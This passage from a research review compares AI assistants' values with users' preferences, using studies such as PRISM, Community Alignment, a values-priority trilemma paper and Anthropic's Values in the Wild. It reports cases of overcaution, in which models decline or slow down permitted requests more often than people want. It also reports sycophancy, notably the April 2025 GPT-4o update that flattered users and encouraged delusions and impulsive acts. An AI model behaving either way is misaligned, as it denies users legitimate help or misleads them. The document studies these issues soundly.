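Exact coordinates, close rankings of models, and claims based on one wording of one question are unreliable. The evidence is also weak on whether models are too traditional or too secular, because their positions on that dimension varied widely.

Even a reliable survey result doesn't directly measure the residual divergence between a model's values and its users'. The people who use an assistant may be younger or better educated than a national sample. A model's score for the importance of God also doesn't show how it would advise a religious user about a family quarrel. Assessing such advice requires people's judgments of actual replies, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset.

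In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to get closer to behaviour by putting eight models through 20 role-played political situations. In one, the model's city decides to protect undocumented immigrants and a friend argues in favour. Each situation develops over four stages, with growing pressure to take a position. Three models scored the replies on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition. One of the three, Claude, was also among the eight tested.

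On average, 4.4 of the ten traits appeared strongly under direct political questions, compared with 4.9 during the role-play. Commitment to a position rose from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale. A short poll may therefore understate the values a model expresses in a longer conversation. But the role-play prompted the model to state its non-negotiable positions, which accounts for some of the increase.

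Seven of the eight models leaned left, with average scores between 25 and 39 on a scale from −100 to 100. Grok scored −8, which was not clearly different from zero. The models acting as judges gave a deliberately balanced reply a score of 15.5, so zero was not neutral and part of the apparent lean came from the scoring. Khetan and Khetan did not compare the models with any population, so their results can't show whether users would find these replies too left-leaning.

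### Benchmarks for safety and values

Some benchmarks score safety and values separately, so comparing the scores should show whether a model that does well on one also does well on the other. The result depends heavily on who decides which value a reply expresses.

GPT-4 produced most of the labels in Value FULCRA, the 2023 dataset that scores replies on Schwartz's ten basic values. Yao and colleagues had it label each reply five times with different instructions and took the majority label. Three people with master's degrees in psychology revised the labels that were inconsistent. In a test on 200 replies, GPT-4's labels were about as consistent as those of the three people. The people agreed with each other much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they labeled from scratch, but seeing the same suggested answer may have influenced them all.

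Safe and unsafe replies formed fairly distinct groups. For example, when asked how much a hitman costs, one model warned that hiring one is illegal, and its reply scored positive on conformity, security and benevolence. Another model gave a price range, which scored positive on achievement and negative on conformity and security. When Yao and colleagues later scored five models on similar prompts, those with better safety scores tended to score higher on security, conformity, benevolence and universalism.

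Safety and values were correlated on these prompts. This was almost inevitable because the prompts were designed as provocations, and a reply that declines to help with a crime also supports security.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents an online platform that scores 33 models on 27 dimensions: Schwartz's ten values, five moral foundations, six traits proposed for language models and six kinds of safety. The platform gives the models open-ended requests, which are closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is. A large language model identifies the values in each reply, and a smaller model trained for the task assigns the scores.

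In one example, models chose between learning by experience and traditional structured teaching. OpenAI's o3-mini favoured learning by experience, which the system associated with self-direction and stimulation. DeepSeek-R1 favoured structured teaching, which the system associated with conformity. Both replies are harmless, so no safety score would distinguish them, but parents could reasonably prefer one to the other.

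This shows that permitted answers can differ in the values they express, but not how often they do. The platform's test generator searches for requests that bring out differences between models, so the differences are probably larger than on typical requests. The 2025 paper also does not report whether models with high safety scores had high value scores. Such a comparison would need a target for each value, because no level of conformity or hedonism is right for everyone. The platform lets users set their own priorities or compare a model's values with a culture's, which is more informative than an overall ranking.

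### A direct comparison and its labels

Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?*, made a direct comparison using Mis-Align Bench, a benchmark that covers safety, values and culture. They started with copies of two models already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and further tuned each copy on a dataset for just one of the benchmark's three areas.

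Their main score combines coverage, the percentage of misaligned outputs that automatic checks flag, and the false failure rate, the percentage of aligned outputs that the checks wrongly flag. The table shows the results for one of the models, TrinityX, on the part of the benchmark about value violations.

| Version of TrinityX | Coverage | False failure rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0 | 20.4 | 79.5 |
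| Tuned for safety | 91.3 | 45.7 | 68.1 |
| Tuned for values | 94.8 | 53.1 | 64.6 |
| Tuned for culture | 85.3 | 39.4 | 72.4 |

The version tuned for safety scored 11 points below the original on values. The other model showed nearly the same drop, from 78.9 to 69.0. But the version tuned for values scored even lower on values. This makes it more likely that tuning on any one narrow dataset raised the false failure rate than that safety training damaged the models' match with human values.

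The safety dataset was also an odd choice. It came from research on how training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave more widely, which is very different from teaching a model to refuse harmful requests.

The labels are a further weakness. A small model, Llama 3.1-8B, decided whether each reply in the dataset was acceptable on safety, values and culture, and a reply counted as aligned only if it passed all three. Three researchers checked 300 examples, but only to see whether another model had assigned the prompts to the right topics. Nobody from a population whose values were at issue judged the replies.

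The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for its dataset, 382,424 examples in one place and 24,499 in another. On the safety part of the benchmark, coverage of 97.6 and a false failure rate of 56.1 should give a combined score of 60.6, not the published 63.4. Mis-Align Bench is therefore poor evidence that safer models match people's values less well. It and the other benchmarks leave the relationship between safety and values on ordinary requests largely unmeasured.

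### When matching values increases harm

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, studied the reverse case, how tuning a model to particular human values affects its safety. They tuned 154 copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each to a different profile of Schwartz's ten values. Fourteen profiles were extreme, such as one that treated hedonism as very important and every other value as unimportant. The other 140 belonged to real respondents in the European Social Survey, chosen because their answers were close to the extreme profiles.

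The researchers tuned the models on arguments about social issues, labelled with the values behind them. The tuned models' answers to a values questionnaire were closer to the target profiles than those of a model given the profile only in its instructions. The researchers then had the models continue toxic sentence openings and measured how often the result was toxic.

| Model | Probability of toxic text (per cent) |
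|---|---|
| Llama 2 without further tuning | 17.0 |
| Tuned on general instructions (two datasets) | 4.9 and 5.9 |
| Tuned to summarize dialogues | 17.6 |
| Given value profiles in its instructions | 17.7 |
| Tuned to value profiles (average of 154) | 30.9 |

A classifier rated only five of the more than 8,000 arguments in the tuning data as potentially toxic. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models behaved more like people with the values they were tuned toward, including in harmful ways. In their analysis, models with more weight on hedonism gave more harmful replies about sexual content and physical harm. Models with more weight on achievement produced less hate speech, while those with more weight on power produced more hate speech but fewer replies involving deception or violence.

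However, the increase in harm was not consistent. On direct requests for harmful help in three categories, the versions tuned to values had slightly lower average harm scores than the untuned model. In the deception category, they averaged 3.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.51 for the untuned model. The real profiles also came from people with unusually lopsided priorities, so a model tuned to a more typical person might be less toxic.

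Choi and colleagues told models tuned to value profiles to disregard self-direction, a value associated with higher harm scores in the category of adult content. The average harm score in that category fell from 4.10 to 2.45, a larger drop than with an instruction to be safe. They did not measure whether the models still matched their value profiles when told to disregard self-direction, so it is unclear how much of that match a user would have to give up for the added safety.

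## Studies that ask people which answers they prefer

Some researchers show people several replies to the same request and ask them to rate the replies or choose one. Comparing these judgments with how models respond to the same requests comes close to measuring the residual divergence. Like the opinion surveys about religion or authority, though, this comparison can't show whether removing harmful content caused the divergence.

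### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They included samples roughly matched to the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. All participants spoke English, and White, Western and educated people were overrepresented.

Each participant held up to six conversations in late 2023: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. Without being told what a good answer was, the participant rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

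The models' rankings depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Claude 2 did well in open conversations but poorly in controversial ones. However, rankings also differed noticeably between random samples of 100 participants, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

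In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a person's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25 per cent if people chose at random. So people preferred another model's answer more than half the time, though perhaps often because it was better written rather than because it suited their values.

Refusals lowered a model's ratings more than disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" did. This is some evidence that a model becomes less aligned with its users when it declines controversial but permitted questions. The evidence is weak because the analysis did not separate those refusals from justified ones, and because refusals and formatting together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in ratings.

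Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were men, the rest of the US sample tended to be less satisfied than when the 100 were representative. When all 100 were White, average satisfaction across the whole sample was slightly higher, but people who were not White were less satisfied.

### Everyday requests in five countries

PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so few of them rated answers to the same request. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, everyone who saw a given request chose from the same replies. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips or one for help choosing electronics for a five-year-old niece, and chose one of four replies to each.

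Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote all four replies. One was its default reply, and the other three followed an instruction to reflect different perspectives on some dimension of values. For those three, the researchers picked one reply for each end of the dimension and one balanced reply. For 70 per cent of the requests, the dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's two: traditional versus secular-rational, or survival versus self-expression.

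A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. A person's score on each dimension was the average of the scores for their choices on that dimension. For example, someone who chose two secular replies, one balanced and one traditional would score 0.625.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in their own words. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was to one side or the other of the balanced reply that people had seen. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

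People's scores clustered around the balanced midpoint but varied widely in every country. The models' scores in English were nearly all on the secular-rational and self-expressive side. Their scores in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

The five countries' scores were similar, although these two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues think this is because requests for travel tips or writing help are much less political than questions about God or abortion. If so, knowing a user's country would help an assistant very little with such requests.

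### What the 41 per cent measures

The best-known result is that the models' English answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. The researchers took the lowest score that any model received on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people liked the models' answers or how many of the answers people liked. Someone more secular than every model would count as matched, but someone just below the lowest model would not. Since people's scores cluster near the middle, where the boundary probably lies, a small shift in one model's score could change the figure considerably.

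A more serious problem is that each person's score is based on very few choices. Of the 20 requests a person saw, about 14 concerned the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, or about seven per dimension if they were evenly divided. The main analysis also excluded every case in which the person chose the default Llama reply, which would leave about three choices per dimension in the United States.

Suppose people had no preferences and chose at random among the three remaining replies. With three choices per dimension, about 30 per cent of them would score below 0.2 or above 0.8 on a given dimension, so they would appear to have strong and varied values. If the lowest model score on each dimension were 0.5, about 40 per cent of these random choosers would count as matched, which is almost exactly the published figure.

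The calculation means that the 41 per cent alone is weak evidence of diverse values. It doesn't show that people chose at random, and it depends on where the boundary was, which the paper shows only in a plot. The models' scores were averages of many more answers, so they would vary less even if the models were as diverse as people. This difference in averaging doesn't affect the finding that the models lean to one side.

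### How often people chose the ordinary reply

Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the default reply. It was usually on the secular or self-expressive side, so including it gave people two options on that side and only one on the other. But excluding it also removed the cases in which people preferred a model's usual answer.

These cases were common. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the default reply; random choice would give 25 per cent. The last column shows the total variation distance if Llama always gave this reply.

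| Country | Chose the default reply (per cent) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 0.39 |
| Italy | 53 | 0.47 |
| France | 51 | 0.49 |
| Brazil | 45 | 0.55 |
| India | 35 | 0.65 |

These distances estimate the residual divergence fairly directly, though only for one model and one set of replies. They suggest that Llama's ordinary reply suited Americans much better, and Indians much less well, than the 41 per cent figure implies.

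The estimates could be too high or too low. Some people who chose the balanced reply might have been almost as happy with the default. Others may have chosen the default only because the alternatives, which Llama wrote to express particular perspectives, sounded forced. Outside the United States, most people saw a professional translation of Llama's English reply, not what Llama would have written in their language. Using translations may exaggerate the distance in India, since some models answered differently in Hindi.

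### Why similar replies hide what people want

To collect preference data, researchers usually sample several replies to the same request from a model and ask people to compare them. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One person might want a reply that draws on their faith, and another might want secular comfort. If all the replies are secular, the religious person can only pick the best of them, and their choice will be recorded as a preference for secular comfort.

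Four samples are often too few to include an uncommon reply. If a model gives a certain kind of reply 4 per cent of the time, the chance that it appears at least once in four independent samples is 15 per cent (1 − 0.96⁴). Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four contained a traditional reply 15 per cent of the time, on average, and a survival-oriented reply 30 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

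The researchers instead used negatively correlated sampling, which makes a reply less likely to appear if the set already contains a similar one. They did this by simply asking one model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values". The instruction didn't mention religion, tradition or security, but the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented reply to 53 per cent.

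To test whether this helps training, they took the opening messages from PRISM and created three sets of candidate replies:

- four independent replies from Llama;
- PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models;
- four deliberately different replies from Llama.

GPT-4o then played a person with a particular value and chose the reply closest to that value. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models, either by including examples in the instructions or by fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged how often each adapted model expressed the value better than the original. The fine-tuned models did so close to half the time with either set of independent replies, which means they had learned almost nothing, and about 70 to 90 per cent of the time with the deliberately different replies. Having one model write varied replies was therefore more useful than sampling from 21 models.

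This is good evidence that preference data must contain a kind of reply before a model can learn that some people want it. But GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so this doesn't show that people prefer the adapted models. To get choices from real people, Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Each opening request came with a default reply and three deliberately different ones.

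### Which value comes first

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked whether the available models include one that suits each kind of user. They chose five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy (letting people decide for themselves) and equity (fairness between groups). They then wrote one dilemma for each of the ten possible pairs of values.

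The researchers recruited adults in the United States and kept the answers of 1,649. Everyone answered each dilemma twice, with the options in opposite orders, and the researchers counted only consistent answers. People were consistent 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice, so most of the consistent choices were not random. A person's profile is the share of their consistent choices that went to each value.

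Models answered the same dilemmas in 21 wordings. Of the 27 models tested, 23 were consistent enough to include in the main comparison.

| Value that came first | People (per cent) | Models (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6 | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1 | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6 | 7 |

Autonomy or helpfulness was the top value for 37 per cent of people but for none of the models. The choices behind these profiles are easier to interpret, so the next table shows the option most people chose in each dilemma, the value the researchers assigned to it, and how often people and models chose it.

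| Dilemma | Option most people chose | People (per cent) | Models (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical sketch using male stereotypes | Write it as asked (autonomy) | 74.4 | 30.2 |
| Feedback on a flawed novel | Advise against submitting it yet (honesty) | 71.6 | 87.1 |
| Resignation letter after a bad day | Talk through the decision first (helpfulness) | 64.1 | 98.4 |
| Patient giving up chemotherapy | State the evidence first (honesty) | 61.8 | 99.1 |
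| Loan rejections in poorer areas | Keep the risk thresholds (safety) | 57.5 | 38.6 |
| Stopping an antidepressant alone | Explain the risks and suggest care (safety) | 57.3 | 91.9 |
| Student paper on racial achievement gaps | Include the contested research (honesty) | 56.5 | 14.7 |
| Long-range drone for disaster relief | Help with the full design (autonomy) | 54.8 | 14.2 |
| Claim that a company hid drug data | Present all the evidence (honesty) | 53.2 | 48.3 |
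| Choosing a building contractor | Recommend the best bid (helpfulness) | 52.2 | 65.0 |

With only two options, the total variation distance is the difference between the models' and people's percentages for either option, so it averages about 0.28 over the ten dilemmas. Even where the models agreed with the majority of people, they were often almost unanimous while people were divided. For example, nearly every model answer favoured talking through the resignation first, but more than a third of people would simply have written the letter.

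Some of these dilemmas, such as those about the drone and the antidepressant, are close to what a developer might class as harmful. Those about the satirical sketch and the resignation letter are not, and their distances are 0.44 and 0.34.

### A lower bound on mismatch

Mitic and colleagues proved a lower bound on how badly a set of models must serve some users. They score how well a model suits a user by multiplying the user's weight on each value by the model's weight on it and adding the results. A user's menu regret is the gap between the highest score any possible model could get for that user and the highest score among the models on offer.

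Let m be the difference between the user's largest and second-largest weights, and let β be the largest weight that any available model gives to the user's top value. Then:

menu regret ≥ (1 − β) × m

The ideal model under this measure puts all its weight on the user's top value. Every real model puts at least 1 − β of its weight on other values, each of which matters to the user at least m less than the top value.

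Suppose an invented user has weights of 0.40 on autonomy, 0.20 on honesty, 0.20 on safety, and 0.10 each on helpfulness and equity. For this user, m is 0.20. The highest weight on autonomy among the 23 models is 0.16, so the regret is at least 0.84 × 0.20, or 0.168. Grok 4 is the best of the 23 for this user, with a score of 0.202. The ideal model would score 0.40, so the actual regret is 0.198, and no other choice among the 23 would reduce it.

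But a model with exactly this user's profile would score only 0.26, which leaves a regret of 0.14. Most of the supposed mismatch would therefore remain even if the model weighed the values just as the user does. Because the measure is linear, a model gets the highest score by putting all its weight on the user's favourite value. Few people would want such an assistant, and this user preferred other values in six choices out of ten.

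Mitic and colleagues also tried a more natural measure, the distance between a user's profile and the nearest model's. By this measure, the 23 models reduced the average distance by only 17.5 per cent compared with a single model whose profile was the average of everyone's. Three well-chosen profiles reduced it slightly more than all 23 models did. So the conclusion that models are too alike doesn't depend on the linear measure.

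Another prominent result depends on how regret is measured. A pair of models devoted entirely to honesty and autonomy had 47 per cent less regret than the 23 real models under the linear measure, but was 3.6 times worse than them under the distance measure.

### How much depends on the test

Each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas, so anyone who answers all ten consistently can give a value a weight of at most 0.40. This limit nearly guarantees the paper's finding that no model gives more than half its weight to any one value.

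The results also depend on how the answers are labelled. In the resignation dilemma, talking through the decision counts as helpfulness and writing the letter counts as autonomy, but many people would call writing the letter the helpful response. Each pair of values is tested with one dilemma, so a different scenario or label could change which value comes first. People also don't have a firm ranking of the five values. Among those who answered every dilemma consistently, only 22.6 per cent made choices that fit a single ranking, compared with 11.7 per cent expected by chance.

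As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers measured people much more briefly than models. To check whether this affected the results, they repeatedly drew a single answer per dilemma for each model, as they had for people. At least one model put autonomy first in only 3.3 per cent of these draws, but at least one put helpfulness first in 83 per cent. The result for autonomy, which concerns 19 per cent of people, is therefore much more robust than the result for the full 37 per cent.

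Measuring people briefly also exaggerates how narrow the models are. The models' profiles covered about 2 per cent of the volume that the people's profiles covered. When the researchers compared the 23 models with 23 random people and measured both equally briefly, the models' profiles covered 23 per cent.

The results have some limits. The participants all lived in the United States, and the researchers recruited them to span the political spectrum, not to represent the country. The test covers only default behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a model would write the sketch as asked if the user insisted. It also forces a choice between two options. This can matter a lot, as the ranking of nationalities vanished when GPT-4o had a neutral option. In practice, an assistant could write the sketch and then suggest changes.

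### Is the gap growing?

In five of six model families, all but Grok, autonomy tended to carry less weight in newer versions than in older ones, a trend unlikely to be due to chance. The share of choices favoring autonomy fell by an average of 22 percentage points in the two low-stakes dilemmas, about the resignation letter and the sketch, but by less than 1 point in the high-stakes ones, about the drone and chemotherapy. Mitic and colleagues conclude that safety training working as intended can't explain the decline.

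This bears on whether removing harmful content widens the divergence, because models could extend caution learned from dangerous requests to harmless ones. The evidence is suggestive at best. The averages come from two dilemmas of each kind, and the small high-stakes average includes large shifts in opposite directions, from 35 per cent to zero for Gemini and from zero to 41 per cent for Grok. Developers also changed much else between versions, and the researchers did not identify a cause. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the latest.

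### Ratings of political slant

A participant's politics barely predicted which of the five values came first, so these profiles reveal little about whether models suit people of different parties. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied this directly by putting questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and having Americans compare the replies without knowing which models had written them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

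*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reported that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, while the average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's were not clearly different from neutral. In one example, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

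The researchers also asked about the quality of the replies, which is closer to a preference than perceived slant is. When they instructed the models to be neutral, people found the replies less slanted and better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated replies without a slant higher in quality than replies that leaned their own way.

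People who disagree about the death penalty may still agree that an assistant shouldn't take a side. So a model whose answers to opinion surveys match the public's could be further from what users want than a model that lays out both cases. The evidence from the neutral instruction is stronger than the comparison of quality ratings, since people may call a reply unslanted partly because they think it is good.

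*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) objects that people may answer such surveys insincerely to send a partisan message. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, and insincere answers would not explain why Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant. A model may also adjust its answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that tests of political bias may partly measure this adjustment, in which case a model has no single default slant.

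Perceived neutrality is also an incomplete goal. Hall points out that people may see a correct factual statement as slanted, and that a neutral reply can favour the status quo. He also reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's, so developers can't simply replace human raters with a model.

The results go out of date quickly. In Hall's later round, Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. In June 2026, the Washington Post published an analysis of chatbots' political answers using a different method. According to Digital Trends, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other chatbots, though it still leaned left more often than right. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that in the same analysis ChatGPT often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini mostly presented both sides.

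### What people choose and what they value

These choices are an uncertain guide to people's values, partly because people also respond to features of a reply that have little to do with values. PRISM participants, for example, gave higher ratings to longer replies and to replies that ended with a question.

The wording of the task also matters. Mitic and colleagues asked which option represented "better AI behavior", so people were judging how an assistant should treat someone else. A person might want the assistant to slow down a stranger who is about to resign, but expect it to write their own resignation letter at once. Respondents in Zhang and colleagues' survey also judged replies to requests they had not made.

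Repeated choices are better evidence of a person's values than a single choice. If someone picks the traditional reply to requests about weddings, children and grief, a value explains the pattern better than a preference for a certain style does. People's reasons for their choices are also useful evidence, and in the Community Alignment dataset people explained 44 per cent of their choices in their own words.

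Kirk and colleagues asked people what they wanted from a model before they used one, and their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Most people agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. The average rating for whether it should match their values was only 54 out of 100, and individual ratings varied widely. Some users may therefore not mind a difference in values much if the answer is accurate and useful.

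People's choices can also conflict with their interests. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted models to seem more human despite evidence that this can cause harm.

People's views can also change while they use a model. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with the help of a version of ChatGPT that had been given a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no added bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version moved towards its side. If a model's users come to favour its answers after months of use, a later study could find little divergence between the model and its users, partly because the model had changed their views.

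## Observations of assistants in use

Researchers wrote most of the requests in the preference studies, and even PRISM's participants wrote theirs for a study. Records of ordinary use show what people ask outside studies and how assistants reply. Most of this evidence comes from the companies that run the assistants, because few other researchers can see the conversations.

### The values in Claude's replies

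For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply required judgment and not just facts. To protect privacy, they had a Claude model read these conversations instead of reading them themselves. The model listed the values in each reply. A value was any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to shape the reply. If a user complains about a job that doesn't suit them, for example, advice to reshape the role expresses "personal agency", while advice to learn from it expresses "professional growth". The model listed users' values only when users stated them outright.

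This produced 3,307 different values for Claude. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). These values describe good service and reveal little about how Claude chooses between, say, religious and secular comfort. Other values depended on the task, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

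The model also classified how Claude responded to the user's values. It found that users stated or strongly implied values in 64.3 per cent of the conversations.

| Claude's response | All conversations (per cent) | Conversations where the user expressed values (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2 | 43.9 |
| Mild support | 14.5 | 22.6 |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Reframing | 6.6 | 10.3 |
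| Mild resistance | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Strong resistance | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Claude supported the user's values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. The second figure doesn't mean that only one reply in twelve failed to match the user's values. Strong resistance included every refusal and was most typical when users tried to get harmful or explicit content, so a large part of it was the removal of harmful content.

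Other categories can hide a mismatch. Huang and colleagues tried their method on a few public ChatGPT conversations. In one, a user wanted a text arguing that Islamic law forbids foreign-exchange trading, but ChatGPT twice explained that scholars disagree and recommended consulting one. The labelling model classified this as neutral acknowledgement, although the user never got the text. Support is also ambiguous, because in 20.1 per cent of supportive exchanges Claude expressed the same value as the user, and the researchers could not tell whether this was appropriate or mere flattery.

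Six people checked a Claude model's lists of the values Claude expressed in 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and accepted them 98.8 per cent of the time. They judged whether each list was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than matching a list they had written independently, and the team did not test whether the six agreed with one another. The model may also be biased towards finding helpfulness in Claude's replies, since it is a Claude model itself. Even perfect lists would describe only the values Claude expressed, because nobody asked the users whether they wanted those values.

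### Differences between models and languages

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, covered 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three newer models and 20 languages. The researchers sorted the thousands of values into 339 groups and looked for groups that tend to occur together. They found four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. Together these account for only 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values.

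After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the researchers found that Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Opus 4.6 leaned 0.09 towards deference. If conversations follow a bell curve along this axis, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 conversation about 59 per cent of the time. A user might notice this difference only over many conversations.

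Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore get different impressions of its quality. Like the survey results from Liu and colleagues, this suggests that tests in English don't show how a model behaves by default for every user. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know which of these differences users want, so the study can't show which language's speakers Claude suits best.

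### A careers assistant

Early in 2024, a European public employment service launched a careers assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 and drew on databases of jobs and courses. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) analysed its 16,908 sessions from February and March. Many people were only testing the assistant, for instance by asking how to make lasagne, so the researchers selected 1,863 conversations that were more likely to be genuine. From these they took the 187 in which people disclosed something sensitive, such as illness, disability or financial distress. They looked for faults in the assistant's 593 replies in these conversations and grouped the faults under nine values.

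| Value | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Attentivity | Suggesting teaching to someone who no longer wanted to teach |
| Helpfulness | Suggesting computer science to someone who had ruled it out |
| Coherence | Saying hello in the middle of a conversation |
| Constructiveness | Not mentioning how few people succeed as YouTubers |
| Courtesy | Addressing an adolescent as "Dear Sir" |
| Prudence | Suggesting a career in dietetics to someone because they were overweight |
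| Sensitivity | Ignoring a person's practical skills and suggesting intellectual careers |
| Truthfulness | Giving advice on networking to someone interested in computer networks |
| Clarity | Listing job titles without describing the jobs |

None of these replies contains the abuse or dangerous instructions that harm filters look for. Attentivity failures were the most common, at 25.8 per cent, and clarity failures were the least common, at 6.1 per cent. These figures apply only to the sensitive conversations.

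Many of the failures reflect limited ability, and a newer model would probably forget less of what users said. Constructiveness, prudence and sensitivity depend more on judgment. The assistant told some people "It's never too late!", which one jobseeker might find encouraging and another dishonest. The researchers classed such encouragement as a fault, but they could not ask the jobseekers.

The study also shows how a general rule can fail to prevent a specific problem. The assistant technically avoided discrimination by offering everyone a range of careers, but it assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman.

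### A portrait of the user's values

An assistant that knows a user's values can adapt its answers to them instead of giving everyone the same default. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how well a model could infer those values from casual conversation. Twenty people chatted with a chatbot for a month. A model then mapped the topics that seemed to matter to each person, answered questions as that person might, and explained its reasoning. Each participant judged the results in a two-hour interview.

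The participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire based on a version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values. The model predicted their answers with moderate accuracy overall, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean towards self-expression and away from tradition in models' everyday replies, although the scales are different.

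Participants were most willing to accept the model's imitation of them when it matched how strongly they would express a view. They objected when it read too much into something they had said, missed cultural nuances or relied on a stereotype. In one case, the model inferred that a participant had not voted, partly because the person had complained of being bored at work on election day.

By the end, 13 of the 20 people were convinced that AI can understand human values. This suggests that the portraits were persuasive, but it doesn't show whether they were accurate. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them.

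### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training an assistant to please people can also make it work against their interests, even if no one intends that. This happened in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The fault was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the sycophantic update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

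An invented example shows how a small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose that the main reward scores a frank reply 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, then:

advantage of the frank reply = 0.6 × (1 − w) − 0.5 × w

Suppose also that the starting model gives both replies equally often and that β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, is 0.05. Under the preference optimization formula given earlier, the trained model gives the frank reply 73 per cent of the time when w is 0.5, but only 23 per cent when w is 0.6. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually uses.

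OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI said that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

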